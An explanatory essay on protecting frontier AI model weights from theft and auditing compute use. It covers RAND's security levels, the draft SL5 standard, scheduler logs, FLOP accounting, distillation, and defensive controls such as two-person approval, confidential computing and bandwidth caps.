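# Securing model weights and auditing compute use at frontier AI developers

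## What weights, compute jobs and usage logs are

A trained AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time over an enormous amount of text and other data, and anyone with a full copy of them can run the model. A frontier developer (a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI that trains the most capable current models) keeps its weights on clusters, which are large groups of networked AI chips that run jobs together. Securing weights means stopping copies from leaving the systems that should hold them. Auditing compute use means letting someone outside the company check what the chips have been used for.

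RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out the weights, rather than the code or the data, because everything expensive about a model ends up in them. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief has to pay. To use a stolen copy, the thief needs only the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, and enough chips for inference, which means running the finished model to get answers. Many engineers know the architecture, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

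### Where the copies sit

At the usual 16-bit precision, each weight is stored in two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights takes up 2 TB and fits on a consumer drive.

The files are much bigger during training. For each weight, the standard training algorithm stores the two-byte weight itself, a more precise four-byte copy and two running statistics of four bytes each (Han, Jiang and colleagues, *TierCheck*, 2026). That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 TB for the trillion-weight model. The developer periodically saves this whole state as a checkpoint because big training runs are often interrupted. Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training Llama 3.

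Training spreads a model over many chips, and each chip saves only its own shard of a checkpoint. In the experiments in *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a shard was 10–15 GB. Each machine held the shards of its four chips in ordinary memory, then wrote them to a file system shared by the whole cluster. The design of Han and colleagues also puts small, frequent updates in the memory of a neighbouring machine, so that training can resume quickly if one machine fails, and sends full snapshots to remote storage. A half-trained model is therefore in chip memory, the host machines' memory and storage at the same time. Storage is probably the best target for a thief because it holds all the shards together.

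When training ends, the developer can drop the extra 12 bytes per weight, and the copies start to multiply. RAND listed five environments that need protection:

- training itself
- research on the trained model
- internal deployment, for the company's own staff
- the public API, the interface through which customers send requests
- on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model

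A researcher who fine-tunes (trains further) the whole model creates another full 2 TB set of weights. Serving the model also creates copies, because an inference server has to hold the weights in chip memory while it works. At 80 GB a chip, the weights of the trillion-weight model alone fill 25 chips, and a busy service runs many such groups of chips at once, each with its own copy.

Some of these servers belong to other companies. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells access to several developers' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, AWS has one account per developer in each region where Bedrock is available and copies the developer's inference and training software into it. AWS owns and operates these accounts, and the developers cannot access them. The page doesn't mention weights by name, but nobody can serve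 a model without them, so each region that serves the model holds another copy.

The number of such places is growing. Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* reported in October 2026 that servers in India now process requests to three Claude models. *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced a second version of Claude on Google Cloud, which Anthropic manages, in addition to the one Google Cloud already managed. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the two companies began in December to offer Claude in customers' own data centers, on infrastructure that AWS operates. The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user.

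This spread complicates auditing as well as security. Developers cannot enter the Bedrock accounts, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or its customers' prompts. A developer could hand over perfect records of its own clusters and still leave out much of its model's use.

### How a cluster runs a job

To train a model, a researcher writes a script and submits a request to run it on the cluster, for example on 1,024 chips for at most two days. The request goes to the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs on which chips and when. The scheduler queues the request until enough chips are free, then allocates particular machines to the job, starts it and keeps a record of it.

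Slurm is a convenient example of a scheduler because it is free and has a public manual, though a given developer may use a different one. ODU's *SLURM ACCOUNTING (sacct)* (2019), a guide for users of a university cluster, describes how a user first submits a script and gets a job number back. Slurm then writes one or more records for that job to its accounting database, because a job can have several steps.

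The record below is invented. The field names come from SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints such records.

| Field | Sample value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| JobID | 48213 | The number that Slurm gave the job |
| JobName | pretrain_run7 | The name of the job |
| User | rlin | The person who ran it |
| Account | pretraining | The account it ran under |
| Partition | train | The section of the cluster |
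| Submit | 2026-09-14T08:02:11 | When the request came in |
| Start | 2026-09-14T09:30:00 | When the job began |
| End | 2026-09-15T21:30:00 | When it stopped |
| Elapsed | 1-12:00:00 | Running time: one day and 12 hours |
| NNodes | 128 | Number of machines |
| AllocTRES | gres/gpu=1024 | Resources allocated, here 1,024 chips |
| State | COMPLETED | How it ended; others include FAILED, CANCELLED and NODE_FAIL |
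| Comment | baseline, new data mix | Free text |

A usage log, in the sense that matters for auditing, is a collection of such records: which workloads ran, for whom, on which chips and for how long. (A workload is a job or a set of jobs that belong together.)

Some fields in the record are more trustworthy than others. Slurm itself generates the times and the chip allocation, but people supply the name and the comment, so somebody can call a job "pretrain_run7" when it does something else. People can also change some fields afterwards. For example, SchedMD's manual includes a command that modifies the comment of a job already in the database.

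Even a log that nobody has falsified can be misread. The sacct command, run without options, lists only jobs since midnight on one cluster, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. If a job was requeued and ran again under the same number, the default view shows only the latest record. An auditor would need to know to request the records that these defaults leave out.

### What the chips are doing, and how to count it

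The jobs of a frontier developer fall roughly into four kinds. Training produces the model that the company means to release. Experiments are the smaller or discarded runs by which researchers find out what works. In internal inference, staff and automated systems inside the company use a finished model, for instance to write code or to generate training data. Inference for customers is the paid service. (An inference server may show up in the scheduler's records as one job that lasts for weeks, so finding out who used it takes a separate log of requests.)

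The boundaries between these kinds are unclear, and where they are drawn can have financial or regulatory consequences. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported direct development cost of under $6 million. That figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that V3 learned from. Casper and colleagues want developers to count everything that goes into a model, including abandoned branches, teacher models and data production, except work done only to reduce risks to society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended excluding discarded branches. Casper and colleagues consider that a loophole, and it looks like a large one, since a developer can decide after the fact which branches it has discarded. They also call for itemized reports that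 an auditor can check. A related proposal, verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), would have companies regularly report how they divide their compute.

Compute use can be measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Slurm calculates processor time by multiplying elapsed time by the number of processors, and the same calculation works for AI chips. The job in the table held 1,024 chips for 36 hours, so it used 36,864 GPU-hours. Chips differ in speed, so anyone adding up use across a mixed fleet first converts it to a common unit, such as the equivalent in Nvidia H100 chips.

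A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of the kind that makes up nearly all of a model's arithmetic. Regulators like this unit because it measures work done, whatever the chip. A US export rule of 2025 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute. To get from one unit to the other, multiply the chip time in seconds by the chip's top speed and by the share of that speed the job really reached. With round figures of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and 40 percent, the sample job did

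$$36{,}864 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 5.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or about one two-thousandth of the threshold. The 40 percent is an assumption. The record in the table gives no such figure, and a job that held 1,024 chips and left them idle would have the same GPU-hours.

### Four terms from cryptography

Several of the proposals for checking a log rely on the following tools.

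A **hash** is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file of any size. Changing one weight out of a trillion produces a completely different string, and with a good procedure, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

A **digital signature** is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

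A **commitment** is a fingerprint, usually a hash with some random data mixed in, that a party publishes now in order to fix data it may reveal later. A developer that commits to its September log on 1 October can keep the log private, but it cannot quietly swap in another one in November. (It could of course have committed to a false log in the first place.)

An **attestation** is a signed statement from a chip about which hardware and software it is running. *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE, describes how AWS uses attestations in Mantle, a system that serves models on Bedrock. Mantle accepts only signed updates to its inference software, and the services that handle model weights are backed by signed attestations from a security module.

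### Who might do the checking

In the technical literature, a prover makes a claim about its compute and a verifier checks that claim. The prover here is usually the developer. Several parties could be the verifier, and which tools are useful to each depends on how much it is willing to accept without checking.

An auditor works inside the company, with its cooperation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that human audits require some access and trust. Auditors can sample and cross-check, but they mostly have to accept that the systems they are shown are the real ones.

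A regulator has less reason to trust the developer and, given a suitable law, more power to demand documents. But much of what it gets is the developer's own reporting, which the board does not consider a substitute for outside oversight.

A cloud provider knows from its own records how many chips it has rented to a developer, so quantity is where it least needs to trust the developer. The board describes a scheme in which developers notify a government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notice before granting access to the chips. But the big cloud providers are hardly neutral. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic called its cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft as cloud partnerships drive revenue, costs*.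 Amazon holds roughly 9 percent of Anthropic, which trains and runs Claude in Amazon's data centers.

A rival state does not trust the developer, the developer's government, or a chip that might contain a back door. According to the UN board, verification between rival states would need hardware that can detect tampering, and both sides would have to inspect it.

### Why security and auditing depend on each other

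A 2 TB file of model weights does nothing until someone loads it onto chips, so the harm a theft could do depends partly on who else has large clusters and whether anyone can see what runs on them. The victim's usage log records only what runs on its own machines, so it can't show whether the stolen weights are running elsewhere.

The log is much more useful for detecting misuse on the developer's own cluster. An intruder who gains access to the cluster, or a dishonest employee, can run the model on the company's chips without copying anything. Controls that monitor for terabytes of data leaving the network would miss this, but a record of 500 chips busy all weekend on a job that no team recognises might reveal it.

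Auditing also creates openings for thieves. RAND's security levels grade protection by the strength of the attacker it should stop, and from the middle of the scale upwards, RAND's advice includes reducing the number of people authorised to access the weights. An outside inspector can increase that number. An inspector who only reads scheduler records may learn which machines matter, and one who wants to rerun a job and compare the results needs a machine with the weights on it. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes exploiting vendors' access to information and exploiting access that the organisation has approved.

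## The case for securing weights against the strongest attackers

How much protection a model needs depends on who wants to steal it. Defences that stop a lone hacker may not stop a criminal gang, and those that stop a gang probably won't stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, therefore grades security by the attackers it can withstand, so that developers can choose defences to match the attackers they face. The RAND researchers and the group now drafting a standard for RAND's top level think developers have to defend the most capable models against attackers including the leading states.

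RAND was concerned with securing models that could do large-scale harm in the wrong hands. It left out models whose weights nobody considers critical, and it saw no value in guarding copies of a model that its developer has already published. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

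One of the framework's creators argued in a 2025 essay for IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) that companies' own interest in protecting such an expensive asset is not enough, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a compromised model could do. If a foreign state planted a back door in a model for use in a war, for example, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Competition weakens the incentive further, because a developer that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, conclude that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies.

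### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND built its framework from published sources and interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The team first defined five classes of attacker by their resources and abilities, then listed attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting at the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence of a real attack that used it, if several experts said it had been used in attacks that are not public, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

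The result was 38 attack vectors in nine categories. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, also reports these figures. Four of the categories would be familiar to any corporate security team: running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing the security system. Another covers attacks specific to AI. The remaining four are unusual access to data or networks, physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which means recruiting, tricking or pressuring people.

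RAND then asked the experts how feasible each attack vector would be for each class of attacker. Each security level is a set of defences that should probably stop the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of one operation | What the level demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | The good practice of a well-run technology company |
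| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few copies of the weights, few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Much stricter versions of the SL3 measures, for staff and suppliers as well as machines |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and probably government help |

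The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3, and again between SL4 and SL5. These are the two hardest steps for a defender. The first is hard more because of insiders than because of the larger budget, since an employee already has access that an outsider would have to gain.

The numbers look more exact than they are. The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND also described its classes as thresholds on a continuum. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* points out that one of the RAND authors runs an AI security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. I would still prefer the scale to a developer's public assurance that its security is "robust", because a stated level lets people ask which attackers the developer has in mind and then test the claim.

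RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, adds much more detail on the middle of the scale, listing 262 controls against 31 highly feasible attack vectors. Each control is a single safeguard that an organisation can put in place and an assessor can check. RAND expects that a developer could introduce all of them in stages within six to 12 months.

### The draft standard for SL5

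The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025, focuses on the top security level, SL5. It brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft, appeared in March 2026. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head, among others, but state that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

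The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the US standards agency maintains and that high-security organisations commonly use. An overlay keeps the catalogue's text and adds instructions for a special case. This saves work for anyone who already follows the catalogue, and there is evidence that AI needs the additions: Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that the most widely used standards were not designed with AI training in mind. (NIST is developing overlays of its own, under the name Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. That is a separate project.)

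Version 0.1 covers 43 controls in ten families. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on 4 June and also has 43 controls.

| Family | Controls | Main subject of the SL5 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4 | Two people for sensitive operations; quarantine for outside data |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
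| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Escorts, double doors, shielding |
| Program management | 1 | An insider threat programme |
| Personnel security | 3 | Vetting and access agreements |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features in chip contracts |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Tampering, counterfeits, checks on suppliers |
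| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolated networks, encryption, limits on outgoing data |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Signed code; screening for malicious data |

These 43 controls include only those that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues assume that most controls from existing high-security baselines will apply as well, so the shorter list is not evidence that SL5 is less demanding than SL3, which has 262 controls.

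That choice explains why the draft starts with buildings, hardware and people. A software rule can change in a week, but builders can't easily add secure walls and shielding to a data center that is already full of chips. For buildings, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US directive for rooms where intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form one continuous barrier, with shielding against the faint radio signals that computers give off, and wireless devices have to stay outside.

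Chips take even longer. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the model even when an attacker controls the machine around them, and the manufacturer has to design in this protection before the chip goes into production. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation relies on the host machine's processor, and commercial designs leave physical attacks out of their threat models. A developer that wants better chips in 2029 has to talk to chip makers now.

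The draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Someone has to build an organisation that vets staff, repeats the vetting every 13 to 18 months and watches for warning signs in between, all within employment law.

The Task Force wants American labs to have the "optionality" to reach SL5 by 2028/2029, meaning that they could switch it on within six months of deciding to. The date follows from the draft's main use case, a lab that is close to automating AI research completely. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. They argue that a company would gain more from using such a model internally than from selling access to it, which makes the model an obvious target for a rival state.

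If OpenAI is right about 2028 and SL5 security is not ready until 2029, the most valuable models will spend their first year under weaker protection. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, concedes that on the default path SL5 will probably arrive after automated research.

The SL5 draft is in effect a plan for models that a company keeps to itself, at least for a while. The SL5 network has no connection to the outside world and no publicly accessible components, so nobody could sell a model from inside it as developers do now. RAND's 2024 report, by contrast, assumed that frontier models need to be available online. A model that runs in several companies' clouds and in customers' own data centers cannot be at SL5, however well its developer guards the original.

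### Where developers stand now

No developer publishes an independent assessment of its security level, so the public has to rely on informed guesses. In *Security*, a conference talk given as co-lead of the Task Force, Thiergart (2025) put most frontier labs at the end of SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3. She said a few very advanced labs might be starting on parts of SL4, while some seemed to be much lower. She presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody states it publicly. Her position gives her unusually good access to the companies' security teams, but she didn't say which labs were at which level or describe any test.

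The talk dates from May 2025, and much may have changed since. The other public statements are less specific but consistent with it. The 2025 essay for IFP said the United States was still years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, and that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against those states' most determined operations. The Institute for Security and Technology also considers current best practice short of SL5. RAND published a 262-item guide to SL3 in August 2026, which suggests that not every developer had reached even that level.

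All of these estimates come from people who argue for more security, so they call for some caution. I don't think that justifies dismissing them, because nobody on the developers' side has claimed to have reached SL5 either. An error of half a level also would not close the gap between SL3 and SL5, which is the difference between defending against ten attackers with $1 million and defending against 1,000 attackers with $1 billion.

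### Can anyone keep out a leading state?

Even strong security may not stop a state that makes stealing the weights a top priority, because it can recruit insiders, tamper with deliveries, intercept communications and wait for years. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations. They don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement, whether encrypted connections between distant sites can withstand attack by a state, or whether suitable chips will exist in time.

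It is also an open question who decides that a site is secure. In US intelligence, the government accredits these rooms, but under the draft the company's own security chief would do it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification means much. Outsiders can rely on it very little unless somebody else checks it.

The first reply is that protection doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. Thiergart, who expects no containment to hold a superintelligent system forever, argued in her talk that strong security gains time and makes attacks far more expensive. States have a limited number of first-rate operators, and if an operation ties up 1,000 people for years, they can't run it against every lab at once. Each level of security also keeps out less capable attackers, and there are many more criminal gangs than top-tier intelligence services.

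The other part of the case is about engineering. Weights are large, so the draft includes a physical cap on how much data can leave the machines that hold them. An intruder who had defeated every other defence would still have to move terabytes over a very low-bandwidth connection. This is the best argument that weights can be defended even though most secrets cannot. It depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output that has to cross the same boundary, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly.

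The objection is right that no one can guarantee the weights will be secure, but that isn't a reason to stop trying to secure them. It doesn't apply to SL3, which RAND considers achievable within a year.

### The cost to research

Security on this scale gets in the way of work. The draft forbids interactive coding (typing a few lines, looking at the result and trying again) near the weights. All code there must be tested and signed first. Large transfers between sites would have to travel on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several data centers.

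The burden on staff may be greater. Thiergart, the project's own leader, said in her talk that US security clearances are too slow for the industry and that the extreme separation of information in government programs would reduce productivity too much. She also said that the labs employ many technical staff who are not US citizens and whom they can't replace, and that few frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert to be near a data center.

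In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden by dividing the network. Only the systems that need direct access to the weights, such as those for training and inference, are in the most restricted part. Experiments run elsewhere under looser rules and may include code that no human has fully reviewed. The group expects AI systems to write and run much of that code, so a ban on quick experiments would defeat the facility's purpose.

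The more general reply is again optionality. The IFP essay argues that developing the tools for SL5 slows nobody down, because a lab need not deploy them until the danger justifies it. I find this only half convincing. Preparation would leave today's researchers mostly undisturbed, but it would cost money. The same essay puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities in the tens of billions of dollars and says the government should own them. Research would slow once a lab deployed SL5, which by design would happen when its models had become most valuable and a delay of several months would hurt most. A lab in a close race with a rival will be strongly tempted to wait longer.

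That temptation is a good reason to decide in advance what should trigger SL5, and to make the decision binding on competitors too. It doesn't settle whether developers' own commitments can do this. The draft lets each organisation decide which of its models need SL5 protection.

### Capabilities that leak without the weights

A rival may not need to steal a model's weights to copy much of its skill. In distillation, a developer sends many requests to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers, producing an imperfect copy. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

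Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because outsiders can train on the answers a model gives its customers. SL5 would help only by removing public access. Its draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect, and outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query. If a model is on sale, its developer has to defend against distillation by monitoring customers' accounts for suspicious patterns.

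Distilling a model still yields less than stealing its weights. A thief gets the complete model, including abilities blocked in the public version, and can strip out the safety training, while a distiller can learn only from what the interface returns. Developers have also begun to withhold their most dangerous models from the public. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes how, from April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos and OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to approved security partners. Limiting who can query a model makes it harder to distil, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

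Algorithmic insights are a more serious problem for the position. These are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to them and cites a finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose algorithms are one year out of date needs almost three times the chips for the same result.

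An insight can be as small as a couple of lines of code, according to Thiergart, and a researcher can leave the building with the idea in her head. A cap on outgoing data that would delay the theft of terabytes for years does nothing to prevent this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, and the experts they consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Some of these routes require little or no effort from an attacker, such as when an employee says too much at a conference.

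Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know the whole of anything. At the lower levels this is ordinary good practice. At the top two levels it could mean isolated facilities, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and they expect it to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. They don't claim that every insight deserves this protection. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

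I think the weights are still worth guarding even if a thief could steal the insights behind them, because someone with only the insights still has to find the chips and data and carry out the training run. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so protecting the weights may protect some insights too. But a state with plenty of chips and good engineers might well prefer to steal the insights, and applying SL5 to the weights alone would leave those exposed.

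### If open models are only months behind

Open-weight models are models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). R&D World reported that Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek released such models within about three weeks in April 2026. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by only months, someone who steals a closed model's weights gains only those months, and it seems odd to spend tens of billions of dollars to prevent that.

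The value of a few months' lead depends on what can happen in that time. Mythos, for example, finds and exploits flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to roughly 50 partners before anyone else, and R&D World reported that they used it to flag more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. The restriction was meant to give defenders that lead, but an attacker who stole the weights in the first week could have searched for the same flaws before they were fixed.

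The objection is much stronger for a less dangerous model. Once a published model can do the same things, there is little left to protect, and it makes sense to move the security budget to the newest model. That fits the principle of matching protection to the threat quite well. It also implies that a developer should regularly review its list of protected models and remove some.

Thiergart replies differently for the case in which China draws level or pulls ahead, arguing that a rival that no longer needs to steal a model may still want to sabotage it. Once AI systems do most of the research on their successors, she argues, progress could accelerate so quickly that a lab set back by days, weeks or months might never catch up. The sabotage could cause a slight, steady loss of performance that wastes the lab's resources before anyone notices. Other states with strong cyber forces would also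 have reasons to attack.

This worry is plausible, but it changes what the security is for. A limit on outgoing data is the most convincing part of the defence against theft, but it does not stop someone from corrupting what comes in. The SL5 draft requires quarantine, automated screening and human review to protect against poisoned training data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection is not good enough against a sophisticated adversary. As open models come closer to the frontier, the case for SL5 depends more on this part of the draft, which its writers know least about how to build.

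## Controls that keep weights inside the data center

A developer has to combine several controls to keep a 2 TB model's weights inside the data center, because each control stops only some thieves. Encryption, for example, protects the weights from someone who steals a disk, but not from an employee who can log in to a server that has already decrypted them.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

The developer first inventories its checkpoints, fine-tuned variants and backups, deletes the copies nobody needs, and moves the rest to a few storage systems it can watch closely. It then lists every account that can read the weights, closes most of them, and gives the remaining users access for one task at a time, with an expiry date. OpenAI cut back standing privileges (access someone holds all the time, whether or not they need it) in its research environments in August 2026, according to Help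 Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Giving fewer people access to the weights lowers the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights given the chance. The probability that at least one person with access would steal them is about 9.5 percent if 100 people have access and about 1 percent if ten do.

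The main drawback of these controls is delay, because researchers who used to open a checkpoint whenever they liked now have to request access and wait for a response. Deleting old checkpoints also destroys material that an auditor might later want to check.

Reducing the number of copies of the weights helps most in storage systems. It does little for inference servers, because a busy service needs the copies it holds in chip memory.

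### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, an employee who wants to copy or move weights submits a request stating which file, where it will go and why. After a second employee reviews and approves the request, the system records both names and issues a temporary credential that works only for that action. The software has to enforce the rule without an emergency override for administrators, because a thief could use the override to skip the second approval.

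This stops a lone insider and an outsider who has stolen one employee's password. With the same invented numbers, the chance that ten people include two thieves is about one in 22,000, compared with one in 100 for a single thief. That figure holds only if the two act independently. They don't in the case that matters most, because a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one employee can try to recruit a particular colleague.

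Requiring a second person's approval only works if requests are rare, because someone who approves 40 routine requests a day will probably approve the 41st without reading it. This is another reason to reduce access first. The rule should also cover changes to the software that runs near the weights, since an employee who can't copy a file may be able to add a few lines to a program that can. Administrators who maintain the approval system should need a second person's approval too.

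### Interfaces that run the model without exposing it

Most people who work with a model need to send it prompts, train it further or measure how it behaves, none of which requires them to read its weights. RAND gave this as one reason weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture.

The developer can put a service between its staff and the weights. A researcher sends a command from a short approved list, and the service runs it on machines that the researcher can't log in to and returns only the result. To fine-tune the model, the researcher uploads the training data and receives the name of the new version instead of the 2 TB file of weights.

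How much this protects the weights depends on how much data the interface returns. A token of ordinary text is about 4 bytes. If the interface also returns the model's probability for every token in a vocabulary of 128,000, at two bytes each, that adds 256,000 bytes per token. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, want still more. In a model with 100 layers and 10,000 values per layer, the full set of internal values is 2 MB per token, so a study of a million tokens produces 2 TB, as much data as the model itself. A monitor that only counts bytes could not distinguish that study from a theft of the weights.

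Every new kind of experiment needs a new command, which security staff have to review. This slows down the researchers whose work is hardest to predict. A developer will be tempted to add a command that runs any code a researcher likes, and the interface then protects very little.

### Encryption at rest and in transit

A developer encrypts weights at rest (in storage) by scrambling the file with a secret key, usually 32 bytes long. The developer keeps the key elsewhere, typically in a tamper-resistant device that performs operations with keys but never releases the master key. Encryption in transit scrambles data moving between machines, using temporary keys that the two machines establish for each connection.

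Encrypting weights in storage and in transit adds less overhead than the other controls. Modern processors have dedicated circuits for encryption, so the slowdown is usually small. Encryption protects against stolen disks, lost backups, tapped cables and storage exposed to the internet by mistake.

A thief who already has the encrypted weights needs only the 32-byte key to read them, and limits on outgoing data can't stop something that small from leaving. Ordinary encryption also protects the weights only until the model runs. Chips can't compute on encrypted weights at a practical speed, so the server decrypts them first, and anyone who controls the server can read them.

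### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to close that last gap. Processors from Intel and AMD can set up a protected area of memory that the machine's own operating system cannot read, and Nvidia's data center chips have had a matching mode since the H100 generation. Loading a model then works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate key service.
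2. A server starts up in protected mode. Its processor hashes the software as it loads, and the AI chip reports on its own firmware.
3. Both produce attestations, which they sign with secret keys that trace back to the manufacturer.
4. The key service checks the signatures and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. It also checks that the attestations answer a fresh random challenge, so that nobody can replay an old one.
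5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key in a form that only this protected area can open.
6. The protected area decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the AI chip, which decrypts them inside its own package and blocks reads from outside.

The machine's owner never sees the key or the weights. This matters most when a developer runs its model on a cloud company's hardware, because the company's administrators, or an intruder with their privileges, control the operating system but can read only encrypted data.

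Transfers between the processor and the AI chip slow down. Engineers also lose their usual ways of inspecting a running program when it breaks, and every software update needs a new entry on the approved list.

The guarantee covers which software is running, not whether that software is secure. If the approved inference program contains a flaw, its hash still matches and the key service still releases the key. The program also has to send answers to customers, and encryption cannot stop weights from leaking through that channel.

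In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on these systems, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Between them, the attacks broke the confidentiality of protected memory and, more seriously, let an attacker produce a valid-looking attestation for a machine that was not protecting anything. The key service in step 4 above would accept this attestation and send the key. TEE.fail worked against current server processors from Intel and AMD. It also undermined Nvidia's protected mode, because that mode relies on the host processor, a dependence the draft SL5 standard criticises.

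The TEE.fail attack required physical access to the server and administrator control of its software. The equipment cost under $1,000, so physical access is the main barrier. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a remote intruder but poorly against a technician alone in the server room. A developer that relies on it also needs locked racks, cameras and escorts, and has to trust whoever provides them. This is hard to arrange when the model runs in a customer's own data center.

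### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

A bandwidth limit, such as the physical cap in the draft SL5 standard, doesn't depend on knowing who the thief is. The time to move a file of $W$ bytes over a link of $B$ bits per second is

$$t = \frac{8W}{B}.$$

Copying a 2 TB model over a 1 Gbit/s link, which is ordinary for an office, takes about 4.4 hours. At 1 Mbit/s, it takes about 185 days. That gives the security team six months to notice the theft, and by the time the copy finishes, newer models may have made the stolen one less valuable.

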